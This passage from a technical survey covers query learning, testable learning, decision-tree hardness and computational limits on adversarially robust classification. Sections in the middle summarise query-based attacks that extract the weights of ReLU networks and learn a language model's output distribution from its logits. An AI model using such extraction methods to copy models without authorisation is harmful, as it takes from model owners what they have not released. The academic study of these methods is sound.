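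The full proof also handles imperfect labels and concepts with unequal numbers of 0s and 1s. If 20% of the labels are 1, the refuter sets f(x) to 1 with probability 0.2. It keeps the example with probability 0.2 when f(x) and the original label are both 0, and with probability 0.8 when both are 1. An input is then kept with probability 0.8 × 0.2 if its original label is 0 and 0.2 × 0.8 if it is 1, so the balance of labels stays the same.

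If A uses m examples and q queries, the refuter needs on the order of (m + 1/ε²)/ε + q examples. It uses up one label as a biased coin for each answer it invents. Converting the refuter into a learner takes far more examples. With m = 1,000, q = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, the refuter uses about 21,000 examples and the final learner about 10^15, ignoring constants. The theorem rules out an exponential gain from queries, but not a large practical one. The theorem also requires a distribution so spread out that A is unlikely to query a test input by chance. For uniform inputs, this holds as long as m + q/ε² is far below 2^(n/2).

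### What the speed-up depends on

If the inputs are uniform, query algorithms can learn a junta, a function that depends on only k of its n input bits, in time polynomial in n and 2^k. A testable learner must also check, with its own examples and queries, that the assumption of uniform inputs is safe to use. It loses the speed-up if parity functions on k bits are as hard to learn from noisy examples as researchers believe. In that case it needs time at least n^(ck) for some constant c > 0, even with queries. At n = 1,000 and k = 10, 2^k is about 1,000, while n^k is 10^30. Lange and Qiao prove the same limit for testable learners whose error may be several times opt.

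A second result by Lange and Qiao needs no unproven assumption but covers fewer algorithms. Many query learners use queries only to estimate averages, such as the fraction of inputs in some large region that have label 1, or how often flipping the third bit changes the label. These learners never depend on the label of any single input. The standard query algorithms for juntas and decision trees work this way.

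These averages are almost useless when f is random. Flipping any single bit of the input changes a random function's value about half the time, so the refuter can answer such questions without choosing f. For an average over the learner's own training distribution, the refuter can use the average over the original labelled examples.

This gives a lower bound in terms of the statistical query dimension, which is the largest number d of concepts in the class such that any two disagree on almost exactly half the inputs. A testable learner that relies on averages must either make a number of queries that grows as a power of d, or estimate some averages to within an error that shrinks as a power of d. Juntas include the parity functions on k bits, any two of which disagree on exactly half of all inputs under the uniform distribution. For n = 1,000 and k = 10, there are about 2.6 × 10^23 such functions.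 A faster testable learner for juntas would have to use individual labels in some essential way.

Lange and Qiao conjecture a stronger limit, that queries give at most a polynomial advantage over testable learning from examples. Their theorem compares queries with ordinary agnostic learning, which can be much easier than testable learning. One example is learning monotone functions, whose value never falls from 1 to 0 when an input bit changes from 0 to 1. Under uniform inputs, testable learning of these functions from examples requires exponentially many examples in n, while agnostic learning takes roughly 2^(√n) time. The theorem therefore does not rule out a query learner that closes most of this gap. A proof of the conjecture would have to avoid refutation, which for monotone functions is no harder than agnostic learning.

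Queries can still improve the form of a testable learner's output. Earlier testable learners for halfspaces and decision trees were improper because they output a fitted polynomial. Bun and colleagues obtain proper learners that generate their own inputs from the assumed distribution and query the labels. Each learner runs a known proper algorithm on this artificial data, then must check whether the resulting hypothesis also works on the real inputs.

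A hypothesis h is wrong exactly where it differs from the target f, so its error carries over if that region has nearly the same probability under the real and assumed distributions. Bun and colleagues test whether this holds for all hypotheses in the class at once, which is far easier than testing whether the two distributions are equal. If the test fails, the learner rejects.

For decision trees with s leaves under uniform inputs, the proper learner takes time (n/ε)^(O(log(s/ε))), essentially the same as the improper learners take. Bun and colleagues also give a version that doesn't query the target. It first learns an improper hypothesis, then queries that instead. Its error can be as high as 3·opt + ε. If opt is 4% and ε is 1%, the bound is 13%, compared with 5% for the version that queries the target.

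## Targets that queries do recover

Learners that can make queries can learn many targets that no known method can learn from random examples. Most of the algorithms request labels for inputs that share one part and differ in another, then compare the labels. A random sample would almost never contain such inputs.

### Automata and monotone formulas

Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm for finite automata uses both label queries and equivalence queries, since neither kind is enough on its own. Two strings lead an automaton to different states if adding the same ending to both makes it accept one and reject the other. The algorithm therefore keeps a table with a row for each beginning and a column for each ending it has tried. Each cell holds the label of the string formed by joining that beginning and ending, and the algorithm treats beginnings with identical rows as leading to the same state.

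Suppose the target accepts the strings in which the number of 1s is a multiple of three. The learner proceeds as follows:

1. It starts with the empty string as its only beginning and its only ending. The target accepts the empty string and 0 but rejects 1, so the string 1 must lead to a second state. The target also rejects 10 and 11, so nothing yet suggests a third.
2. It proposes a two-state automaton that accepts exactly the strings without a 1. The oracle returns the counterexample 111, which the target accepts.
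3. It adds 1, 11 and 111 to its beginnings. Until now, 1 and 11 have looked alike, because the target rejects both. But if the learner appends another 1 to each, the target rejects the first result, 11, and accepts the second, 111. The learner adds 1 to its endings, which separates the two strings.

The table now has three different rows:

| Beginning | Label of the beginning | Label after appending 1 |
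|---|---|---|
| empty string | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 |

The row for 111 matches the row for the empty string, so a third 1 takes the automaton back to its start state. The learner proposes the resulting three-state automaton, and the oracle answers "yes". The whole run uses 14 labels and two equivalence queries.

Every counterexample forces at least one new row, and an automaton with m states allows at most m different rows, so m equivalence queries are enough. Servedio notes that the running time is polynomial in m and the length of the longest counterexample. A 20-bit password automaton has 22 states, so if counterexamples are at most 40 bits long, the table has at most about 57,000 cells. A learner with only label queries may need more than a million of them.

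Angluin's algorithm for monotone DNF formulas divides the work in a similar way. The learner starts with the constant 0 as its hypothesis, and each counterexample is an input that the target accepts and the hypothesis rejects. The learner changes the counterexample's 1s to 0s one at a time, undoing any change that turns the label to 0. The variables still set to 1 form a term of the target. If the target is (x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ (x₃ ∧ x₄) and the counterexample is 1110, only the third bit can change to 0 while the label stays 1, which leaves x₁ ∧ x₂.

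The learner turns each counterexample into a new term using at most one label query per variable. The formula with 21 terms on 40 variables that required over a million label queries now needs at most 840, plus 22 equivalence queries. Servedio explains that without queries, monotone formulas are essentially no easier to learn than general ones, because a second set of variables can represent the negated bits.

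### Heavy Fourier coefficients

Other query algorithms look for parity functions that partly predict the target. We write the labels 0 and 1 as +1 and −1. For a set S of bit positions, the parity χ_S(x) is +1 if x has an even number of 1s in S and −1 otherwise. The Fourier coefficient f̂(S) of a function f is the average of f(x) · χ_S(x) over uniform inputs. Feldman points out that f and χ_S disagree on a fraction (1 − f̂(S))/2 of the inputs, so they disagree on 40% if the coefficient is 0.2.

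Every function is a weighted sum of parities, with its coefficients as the weights. For example, x₁ ∧ x₂ equals ½ + ½χ₁ + ½χ₂ − ½χ₁₂. The squared coefficients of any ±1 function add up to 1, so at most 100 of them can have size 0.1 or more. The difficulty is finding these heavy coefficients among 2^n candidates.

The Goldreich–Levin algorithm groups the candidate sets by which of the first j positions they contain. A group's weight is the sum of the squared coefficients of its sets. To estimate the weight, the learner draws two random strings y and y′ for the first j bits and one random string z for the rest. It queries yz and y′z, then multiplies the two labels by the group's parities of y and y′. The average of this product is exactly the group's weight, because any parity on the bits of z appears twice and cancels. Random examples would almost never include two inputs with the same z.

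The search starts with all sets in a single group. At each position, it splits every group by whether its sets contain that position, then drops the groups with low weight. To find all coefficients of size θ or more, the learner can drop groups of weight below θ²/4, so at most 4/θ² groups survive each round. For n = 1,000 and θ = 0.1, searching all 2^1,000 sets takes at most 800,000 weight estimates.

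Kushilevitz and Mansour used this search to learn decision trees under uniform inputs. The function that is 1 on the inputs reaching a given leaf at depth d and 0 elsewhere has 2^d non-zero coefficients, each of size 2^(−d), so their sizes add up to 1. For a tree with s leaves, the sizes therefore add up to at most s. If the learner ignores every coefficient smaller than ε/s, the squares of the ignored coefficients add up to at most (ε/s) · s = ε, and at most s²/ε coefficients are left to find. With 100 leaves and ε = 0.05, the learner needs only the coefficients of size at least 1/2,000, and there are at most 200,000 of them.

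The learner estimates these coefficients, adds up the parities weighted by them, and outputs the sign of the sum. The sign can be wrong only where the sum is off by at least 1, so apart from estimation error, the hypothesis is wrong on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The algorithm runs in time polynomial in n, s and 1/ε, but it outputs the sign of a long weighted sum of parities rather than a tree.

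For a tree with 100 leaves, coefficients on sets of 18 or more positions carry at most 5% of the total weight, by a bound that Awasthi and colleagues use. This is why queries near random examples are enough to learn trees. *Top-down induction of decision trees* (2019) lists two extensions. Gopalan, Kalai and Klivans adapted the method to the agnostic setting, and O'Donnell and Servedio found a polynomial-time algorithm for monotone trees that needs only random examples.

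### Ten relevant variables among a thousand

Queries can greatly reduce the work of learning a junta, a target that depends on only a few of its input bits. Suppose the target depends on only k = 10 of n = 1,000 bits. The learner queries pairs of random inputs until it finds two with different labels. It then takes one of them, flips half of the bits on which the two differ, and queries the result. The new input's label differs from that of one of the original two, so the learner keeps that pair and repeats the step. After at most ten of these queries, the pair differs in a single bit, which must be relevant. To find the next relevant bit, the learner repeats the process with pairs that agree on all the relevant bits found so far.

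As long as a relevant bit has not yet been found, a random pair of this kind has different labels with probability at least 2^(−k), which is 1/1,024 for k = 10. About 7,100 pairs per round are enough to find all ten bits with 99% confidence. The learner can then query all 1,024 settings of those bits and write out the exact function, for a total of about 143,000 queries.

Random examples contain enough information for this problem too. By the bound for finite classes, about 15,400 examples are enough to choose a junta with error at most 5%. The obstacle is computing time. *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* gives the computing time under uniform inputs as poly(n) · 2^(O(k)) with queries and n^(Ω(k)) for statistical-query learners, which use random examples only to estimate averages. If we ignore constants in the exponents, the gap is again between about 1,000 and 10^30.

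The lower bound comes from parities on k bits, which are hard to tell apart using averages. It does not cover every algorithm that learns from examples, because Gaussian elimination, which solves linear equations, quickly learns parities when the labels are perfect. But Gaussian elimination fails when labels are noisy, and nobody has found an efficient method for juntas in general. A junta on k bits is a decision tree with at most 2^k leaves, so Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Open Problem* that a polynomial-time algorithm for learning trees from random examples alone would be a breakthrough on juntas.

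### Recovering the weights of a network

When the target is a neural network, the oracle can return a real number for any real-valued input. This is more informative than a label, and for shallow networks such answers can be enough to recover the network.

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and its slope changes where some neuron switches on or off. The single-input network ReLU(x − 1) − 2·ReLU(x − 3), for example, has slope 0 up to x = 1, then 1 up to x = 3, then −1. A learner can find the two breaks by binary search and read off the output weights, 1 and −2, from the changes in slope. With d inputs, d + 1 queries near a point give the slope in every direction. The difference between the slopes on the two sides of a break gives the neuron's incoming weights, up to a common factor.

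The learner still cannot tell in which direction a neuron switches on, because functions such as ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(1 − x) break at the same point and have the same change in slope. These two functions differ by the linear function x − 1, so in *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network*, Daniely and Granot (2021) let the learner choose either direction and correct the result by adding one linear function to the whole network.

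Their algorithm recovers a network with one hidden layer exactly, so the copy gives the same output for every input. The weights must be in general position, meaning roughly that the breaks along each axis are at least δ apart and no neuron's boundary is parallel to an axis. Almost all networks satisfy this for some δ. For h hidden neurons and d inputs, the algorithm makes on the order of hd + h·log(1/δ) queries. With 100 inputs, 50 neurons and δ = 2^(−100), this is about 10,000 queries for 5,100 weights, ignoring constants.

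Daniely and Granot also recover networks with two hidden layers, under two further assumptions. The first layer must have no more neurons than there are inputs, and a change in any first-layer neuron's output must always affect the final output. The second assumption holds for most networks whose second layer is at least 3.5 times as wide as the first.

A first-layer neuron breaks the network's linearity along an entire flat boundary, while a second-layer neuron's boundary bends wherever it crosses a first-layer boundary. This difference lets the learner identify and recover the first layer. It can then choose inputs that produce any given first-layer outputs, and treat the rest as a network with one hidden layer. The result covers most but not all networks of this shape, so it does not settle whether every network with two hidden layers is learnable from queries.

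A learner that only has to approximate the target network doesn't need the weights to be in general position. Chen, Klivans and Meka's 2021 query algorithm for networks with one hidden layer finds a function with small error on Gaussian inputs, for any weights of bounded size. According to *Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs in Fully Polynomial Time* (2026), it is still open whether a learner can do this in fully polynomial time from Gaussian examples alone, even for networks without biases.

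*Robust Regression of General ReLUs with Queries* (2026) studies learning a single ReLU neuron in the agnostic setting. If the neuron's threshold is known and its weight vector has length 1, about min(1/p, 1/ε) + d queries are enough, up to logarithmic factors, where p is the probability that the neuron is active. The learner's error is then at most a constant times that of the best such neuron, plus ε. The 1/p term comes from having to find the region where the neuron is active. If the neuron is active on one input in a thousand, finding that region takes about a thousand queries, unless ε is large enough that the learner can ignore the neuron.

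Deep networks are harder to recover. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) examines an attack by Carlini and colleagues that was meant to recover all the weights of a deep ReLU network in polynomially many queries. In networks trained on small images of digits and clothing, some neurons were active on almost every input. Such a neuron produces no visible break, and the number of queries needed to find an input that switches it off can grow exponentially with the network's depth. If the attack misses the neuron, it also makes errors in the layers above. The paper also presents a modified attack that recovers neurons even when some are always active.

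Other activation functions can remove the problem. *Beyond Overparameterization* (2026) shows how to recover the weights of a network of any fixed depth if each neuron raises its input to an even power of at least 4 and the network's output is a convex function of its input. The number of queries is polynomial for a fixed number of layers L, but the bound includes a factor of the width raised to a power of about L². With three layers and width 10, that factor alone is at least a billion.

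### Language models with low logit rank

In *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) treat a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of T tokens, which are the words or word fragments that the model reads and writes. They do not try to recover the model's weights. The learner can submit any partial sequence and receive the logits, which are the logarithms of the probabilities of each possible next token.

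The assumption concerns a huge matrix in which each row stands for a history (the text so far) and each column for a possible continuation and the token after it. Each entry is the logit of that token, shifted so that the logits for each next-token choice average zero. The model has logit rank d if this matrix has rank at most d, so that every row is a weighted sum of d basis rows. The d weights are then enough to summarise any history. Each new token multiplies the list of weights by a matrix, and the next logits are a linear function of the result.

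Parities fit this description. If a function has d non-zero Fourier coefficients, the d numbers can be the values of the corresponding parities, and reading a 1 flips the sign of every parity that includes that position. The logit of the final token is the weighted sum of the parities. Golowich and colleagues use this connection to derive a weaker version of Kushilevitz and Mansour's theorem. They need queries because even models of logit rank 2 can encode the problem of learning parities from noisy examples.

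Since the rows are exponentially long, the algorithm compares histories only on a small set of test continuations:

1. It samples histories from the model and picks a set of basis histories for each position.
2. It samples new sequences and expresses each of their beginnings as a weighted sum of basis histories, using the test continuations.
3. It checks these sums on fresh continuations. If one fails, it adds that continuation to the tests and starts again.

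Each failure reveals a direction in d-dimensional space that the tests had missed, which can happen only about d times per position. Small errors could still grow exponentially along the sequence, so the algorithm solves a linear program that chooses bounded weights for all positions at once.

The learner outputs a program that generates text. With high probability, the program and the original model assign every event probabilities within ε of each other. The learner is improper, because the program's distribution need not have logit rank d.

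The number of queries is at most about T^13 · d^4 · A^4/ε^4 for an alphabet of A tokens, up to logarithmic factors. This bound is polynomial, but it is about 10^26 even for sequences of 20 tokens from a two-token alphabet, with d = 10 and ε = 0.1.

Real models have low logit rank only approximately. Golowich and colleagues measured the approximation error in OLMo2-1b, an open model with about a billion parameters, using 4,000 histories and 4,000 continuations. The average error fell roughly as d^(−0.1), where d is the rank, but the theorem requires an error below d^(−9.5). Increasing the rank a hundredfold therefore cuts the measured error by about 37%, while the error the theorem allows shrinks by a factor of 10^19. The theorem does not yet apply to such a model, although a simplified version of the algorithm learned to write readable short stories from TinyStories-8M, a very small model.

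The proof allows some departure from low rank because the algorithm avoids bizarre queries. Each query it makes joins pieces of two ordinary samples and changes at most one token at the end of each piece, so the low-rank approximation needs to hold only on average over such sequences. It is an open problem whether the learner could succeed with an oracle that returns a sampled token instead of logits.

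### The cost of a readable tree

People often want a decision tree because they can follow how it reaches an answer, and a sum of 200,000 parities is too long to read. But requiring the learner to output a tree can make the problem much harder.

*Properly learning decision trees in almost polynomial time* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2021) gives a query algorithm that learns decision trees of polynomial size under uniform inputs. It takes time n^(O(log log n)), which is only slightly more than polynomial. It returns a tree no larger than the target and also works in the agnostic setting. The algorithm uses queries to estimate each variable's influence, which is the probability that flipping the variable changes the label.

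Common heuristics put the most influential variable at the root and repeat this in each branch, but this can produce a tree that is far too large. Blanc and colleagues prove that a near-optimal root is always among a short list of influential variables, so their algorithm tries each variable on the list. With ten levels and a list of 20, there are about 10^13 ways to choose the variables along a path, compared with 10^30 if the algorithm considered all 1,000 variables at each level. No one yet knows whether polynomial time is possible, and Bun and colleagues still relied on the 2021 running time in 2026.

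In *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard*, Koch, Strassle and Tan (2023) proved that no efficient algorithm can always find a decision tree as small as the target under arbitrary distributions, even when a constant error is allowed, unless NP = RP. Their proof starts from the vertex cover problem, which asks for the smallest set of points in a network that touches every link. The target has one input bit per point and outputs 1 exactly when the only bits set to 1 are those of two linked points.

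In any tree for this function, the path that the all-zeros input follows must test at least one end of every link. If it tested neither end of some link, the input marking that link would follow the same path and wrongly get the same label. The points tested on the path therefore form a vertex cover, so a small tree requires a small cover.

The converse is less exact, because checking that all other bits are 0 adds many nodes. For a network with n points and m links, a cover of size k gives a tree with at most k + m + mn internal nodes. If every cover needs at least k′ points, the tree has at least k′ + m internal nodes. With n = 100, m = 200, k = 50 and k′ = 60, these bounds are 20,250 and 260, so the tree's size does not distinguish the two cases.

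Koch and colleagues therefore give the function ℓ extra blocks of input bits, which multiplies the informative part of both bounds by ℓ + 1 but leaves the term mn unchanged. With ℓ = 10,000, the first network has a tree of at most 2,520,250 nodes, and the second needs a tree of at least 2,600,260 nodes. They then construct a distribution on which even a tree that is correct on most inputs must be large if the network needs a large cover.

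The links alone define the target, so anyone can answer label queries about it without solving the vertex cover problem. The theorem holds even if the learner receives a complete description of the target and the distribution, so the limit is only on computing time and more queries could not remove it. Koch and colleagues also inferred that the problem takes exponential time. Unlike NP-hardness, that inference depends on the stronger assumption that satisfiability takes exponential time too.

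Koch, Strassle and Tan (2024), in *Superconstant inapproximability of decision tree learning*, proved that the problem stays NP-hard even if the learner's tree may be larger than the target by any constant factor. They take r independent copies of the function and combine their outputs by parity, which raises the ratio between the two tree sizes to the r-th power, so 70 copies turn a 1% difference into a factor of two.

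For target trees of polynomial size, the best known results with queries are:

| Required output | Uniform inputs | Any distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Any function that is fast to evaluate | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| A tree of any size | n^(O(log log n)) | n^(O(log n)) |
| A tree within a constant factor of the target's size | n^(O(log log n)) | NP-hard |

Ehrenfeucht and Haussler's 1989 algorithm runs in n^(O(log n)) time, uses only random examples, and may return a tree with as many as n^(O(log n)) leaves. Koch and colleagues conjecture that queries cannot substantially improve this running time.

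## Robust classifiers that exist but cannot be found in feasible time

An attacker with perturbation budget 0 cannot alter anything, so robust learning at ρ = 0 is ordinary learning, and every limit on queriers carries over. Under the assumptions of Angluin and Kharitonov, for example, no efficient learner with membership queries can robustly learn Boolean formulas. A larger budget does not lower the learner's risk, because the ball around an input contains the input itself, and the robust risk is therefore never below the ordinary error. (Under the constant-in-the-ball definition, a larger budget also rules out problems in which differently labelled inputs lie close together. Error-correcting codes can move such inputs apart.)

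These targets are hard to learn with or without an attacker. A more informative case is a task where ordinary learning is easy and only robust learning is infeasible. *Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2019) proposed this as a possible reason why image classifiers are so easy to fool. At the time, the best defence on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, classified fewer than half of the attacked images correctly, while undefended networks classified more than 95% of unaltered images correctly. The paper considered four explanations for this gap: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too many examples, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet.

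They also gave evidence against the second explanation. If a finite set of classifiers contains a robust one for every possible task, the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the set's size. The proof resembles the earlier one for finite classes, with robust errors in place of ordinary ones. That leaves computing time as a possible obstacle.

### A clue that the attacker can erase

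The construction below is derived from three published ideas. The first is an extra bit that reveals the label, from the first version of the same paper, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018). The second is a pseudorandom function combined with an error-correcting code, which Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019) introduced for this purpose in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*. The third is Gourdeau and colleagues' observation that such arguments can also cover membership queries.

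An error-correcting code turns a string s into a longer string Encode(s), from which a fast decoder recovers s even after someone has flipped up to t bits. The simplest code repeats each bit 2t + 1 times and decodes by majority vote. Let F_k be a pseudorandom function on n-bit strings with secret key k. The task is as follows:

- An input consists of an extra bit b followed by a string w of the same length as a codeword.
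- The target ignores b and returns F_k(Decode(w)).
- The distribution picks a uniform s and produces the input with w = Encode(s) and b = F_k(s), so on real data the extra bit equals the label.
- The attacker may flip up to ρ bits, where ρ is at least 1 and at most t.

For example, let t = 1, s = 01 and F_k(01) = 1. The real input is 1 000 111. The attacker can flip the extra bit, which gives 0 000 111, or a bit of the codeword, which gives 1 010 111, for instance. Both inputs still decode to 01.

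An ordinary learner needs no examples to output the function that reads the extra bit. This function has error 0, but its robust risk is 1 because the attacker can always flip that bit.

The target itself is a robust classifier. The decoded string stays the same after up to t flips, so the target returns the correct label throughout the ball. Its robust risk is 0 under both definitions, and anyone with the key can evaluate the target quickly.

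Suppose an efficient learner with membership queries could find a hypothesis h with robust risk at most 1/2 − γ. For every s, the input with extra bit 0 and codeword Encode(s) is within one flip of the real input. Whenever h is correct throughout the ball around the real input, it must return F_k(s) on this one too. We can therefore use h to predict F_k(s) for a uniform s with probability at least 1/2 + γ.

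We can train h using only queries to F_k. To supply a random example, we pick s, query F_k(s) and assemble the input. To answer a membership query, we decode w and query F_k on the result. The whole procedure then efficiently predicts a pseudorandom function from queries, which the earlier distinguisher argument showed to be impossible. The constant function 0 has a robust risk of about 50%, so no efficient learner can do noticeably better than a constant.

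The limit is on computing time, not on the number of examples. A key whose function agrees with F_k on 95% of strings gives a classifier with robust risk at most 5%, so the earlier figure of 1,870 examples for 128-bit keys also applies here.

Membership queries fail here for the two reasons given earlier. A query within distance t of a training example decodes to the same s, so it returns a label the learner already has. A query farther away can return F_k at a new string, but that value doesn't help the learner predict F_k at any other string. If the learner still had the oracle at test time, it could defeat the attacker by querying the altered input.

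The distribution in this task depends on the key, because the extra bit must equal the label. Ordinary learning is easy only when each target is paired with its own distribution. If the extra bit were chosen at random, ordinary learners would also fail to learn the same targets.

### The published constructions

Gourdeau and colleagues proved the most general version. They start from any class that is hard to learn in the ordinary sense, write each input bit 2ρ + 1 times, and append the label. An efficient robust learner for the new task, under either definition of robust risk, would give an efficient ordinary learner for the original class. With ρ = 10 and n = 128, inputs have 2,689 bits, and the attacker can change at most 10 of them, less than 0.4%. Gourdeau and colleagues point out that a better code lets the attacker change a larger share of the input. With a BCH code, a standard algebraic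 code, the input needs only about 200 bits, so ten flips change about 5% of it.

Degwekar and colleagues use codes that correct errors in up to one eighth of a codeword's bits, whatever its length. In their version, the codeword encodes a string x and one more bit, which equals F_k(x) in one class and the opposite in the other.

Bubeck and colleagues built two tasks. In the first, inputs are points in d-dimensional space, and both classes look like the same Gaussian cloud except in a few hidden directions. In those directions the classes are well separated, but their means, variances and many higher moments match those of a Gaussian. An extra coordinate reveals the class. The proof covers statistical-query learners, which receive averages over the data and never choose an input to have labelled. Without the extra coordinate, such a learner needs exponentially many queries, even if the averages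 are exponentially precise.

Their second task is to distinguish random strings from the outputs of the Blum-Blum-Shub generator, which works modulo a product of two secret primes. Its outputs look random to anyone who does not know the primes, but someone who does can recognise them. An extra bit again reveals the class.

Degwekar and colleagues found a gap in this argument. The test that uses the primes works only if part of the string arrives intact. If the attacker flips a few bits, the known remedy is to try every way of undoing the flips, and there are about 2.6 × 10^23 ways to undo ten flips in 1,000 bits. The published version acknowledges the gap and adopts their fix of encoding the string with an error-correcting code.

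| Task | Assumption | Learners it defeats | What a robust classifier can withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden directions (Bubeck and colleagues) | none | those that use statistical queries | distance of order (log d)^0.49, for inputs of length about √d |
| Generator outputs, with a code (Bubeck and colleagues) | squares modulo a composite number are hard to recognise | all efficient learners from random examples | a constant fraction of the bits |
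| Pseudorandom function in a code (Degwekar and colleagues) | one-way functions exist | all efficient learners from random examples | one eighth of the bits |
| Repeated bits (Gourdeau and colleagues) | some class is hard to learn | all efficient learners from random examples, and queriers if the original class is hard for them | ρ flips, with 2ρ + 1 copies of each bit |

In some tasks, a robust classifier exists but is too slow to use. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) added this case to the original four explanations. Suppose a pseudorandom generator with no secret shortcut stretches 500 bits to 1,000, and the task is to tell its outputs from random strings. One robust rule is to answer "generated" if some output lies within 50 bit flips of the input. If an attacker flips at most 50 bits, this rule is always right on generated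 strings, and it can be wrong on a random string only if the original string was within 100 flips of an output. The probability of that is below one in a billion because there are so few outputs. But no efficient classifier can do noticeably better than guessing, even without an attacker, so a better training method would not help.

### Are these tasks too artificial?

Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi (2020) call the earlier tasks artificial in *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise*, because the tasks do not correspond to natural concept classes. Bubeck and colleagues partly agree. They think the most important open question is whether robust learning is hard for natural distributions, and add that nobody agrees on what a natural distribution of images is.

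A second construction by Degwekar and colleagues does without the extra bit, which is the most contrived part of the first. A random matrix defines a set of codewords of m bits. One class consists of these codewords, and the other consists of the same codewords with every bit flipped. On unaltered data, linear algebra separates the classes, and the learner can also generate new examples. Once the attacker flips a few random bits, the task becomes as hard as learning parity with noise. Someone who built the matrix with a hidden trapdoor can still classify the altered strings if the number of flips is at most of order √m. For m = 10,000, that is about ten flips, while a classifier with unlimited time could handle about a thousand.

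Degwekar and colleagues consider this task more natural, though they admit this is subjective. It also gives less protection against learners that make queries, because an oracle that labels altered strings acts like a decryption oracle, and the assumption about noisy parities does not cover learners that have one.

Another reply uses the usual argument, described in *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026), that a concept class is hard to learn if it can express a hard function. Neural networks can compute both the decoder and F_k, so no efficient algorithm can robustly learn all networks on all distributions. This leaves open whether photographs resemble the hard cases.

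Degwekar and colleagues also proved a converse. Suppose a robust classifier exists, but one fixed, efficient attack defeats every efficient learner. The robust classifier can tell the attacked versions of the two classes apart, so their distributions are very different, yet no efficient algorithm can distinguish them. By a known theorem, one-way functions then exist. If the learner can also generate fresh examples, the task gives a weak form of public-key encryption, in which the sender encrypts a bit by attacking an example from the corresponding class and the receiver decrypts with the robust classifier. Degwekar and colleagues would be surprised if classifying images produced cryptography, so they suggest that natural tasks with robust classifiers may also have efficient robust learners that nobody has found yet.

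The theorem gives only limited support to this hope. It requires a single attack that works against every learner, whereas attackers usually tailor their alterations to a particular classifier. Degwekar and colleagues know of no way to obtain one-way functions from tailored attacks. The theorem also requires that a randomly generated task be hard. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) notes that proving that PAC learning is hard requires less, since a PAC learner fails if even one target in the class defeats it.

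### Robust training for simple classes

Another reply to the objection is to study classes that people already use. In adversarial training, a common defence, the learner looks for parameters that fit both the training inputs and altered versions of them. Robust empirical risk minimization (robust ERM) is an idealised form that finds the class member with the fewest robust errors on the sample. Under the constant-in-the-ball definition, label queries cannot make this minimization easier, so the only difficulty is computing time.

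For halfspaces, the worst attack is easy to calculate. If the attacker can move each coordinate by at most ρ, it moves each one the full ρ against the sign of its weight. With weights 2, −1 and 3 and ρ = 0.1, this lowers the weighted sum by 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 3) = 0.6. If some halfspace is robustly correct on the whole sample, a learner can find one efficiently by requiring every training example to be correct by a margin as large as the change the attack can cause.

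*On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan, 2019) shows that the next simplest class, degree-2 polynomial threshold functions, is much harder to learn robustly. These functions return the sign of a quadratic polynomial. Without an attacker, they are easy to learn on every distribution because the polynomial's value at a known input is linear in its coefficients, so a linear program can find coefficients that fit the sample (5,151 of them for 100 variables). With an attacker, even checking whether a classifier is robust at one input means maximizing a quadratic over a box, which is NP-hard.

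This alone does not make robust training hard, because the learner might choose another polynomial that is easier to check. Awasthi and colleagues therefore construct a sample of about n² points such that any polynomial fitting the sample must be close to xᵀAx − z, where x has n coordinates and z is one additional coordinate. The matrix A encodes an NP-hard problem. Let M be the largest value of xᵀAx when every coordinate of x is 1 or −1. The problem is to decide whether M is below a bound s or exceeds it by a certain factor.

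One sample point has x = 0 and z = 2ρ, with ρ = 1/s, so the polynomial is −2ρ there. The attacker can lower z to ρ and set each coordinate of x to ρ or −ρ, which raises the value to Mρ² − ρ. This value is negative exactly when M < s. For example, take s = 200, so ρ = 0.005. If M = 150, the value is −0.00125 and the attack fails. If M = 300, the value is 0.0025 and the attack succeeds.

Thus, unless NP = RP, no efficient algorithm can tell whether some quadratic classifier has robust error 0 or all of them have robust error above a certain level. Awasthi and colleagues extend this to any constant level below 1/4. They also give an efficient learner for the case in which a classifier with robust error 0 exists, but the classifier it produces resists only perturbations smaller than ρ by a factor of order √(log n).

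Awasthi and colleagues describe the result as hardness of robust learning, but the theorem directly rules out only a learner that either returns a robust classifier or correctly reports that none exists. The problem may be easier when a robust classifier is guaranteed to exist. On the sample above, a learner with that guarantee could reconstruct A from the points and return xᵀAx − z, although it could not efficiently check that this polynomial is robust. The theorem also covers only proper learners, so an improper learner might still succeed.

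Learning halfspaces robustly becomes hard again when no halfspace fits the data. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that matching the best robust risk is then infeasible, so they allow some slack. For example, the learner's halfspace need only resist perturbations up to 0.9ρ, and its robust risk may be up to 1.1 times the best possible, plus ε. For inputs of length at most 1, their proper learner takes time 2^(O(1/ρ²)) times a polynomial in d/ε if the attacker's budget limits Euclidean distance. If the budget instead limits the change in each coordinate separately, the time is d^(O(1/ρ²)) times a polynomial in 1/ε. With d = 1,000 and ρ = 0.1, the exponential factors are about 10^30 and 10^300, ignoring the constants in the exponents.

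They also proved that no proper learner can do much better in the second case, assuming a gap version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The gap version implies the ordinary hypothesis, so if OpenAI's AI has refuted the ordinary hypothesis, as 许 reported in 2026, the gap version is also false and this lower bound is unproven.

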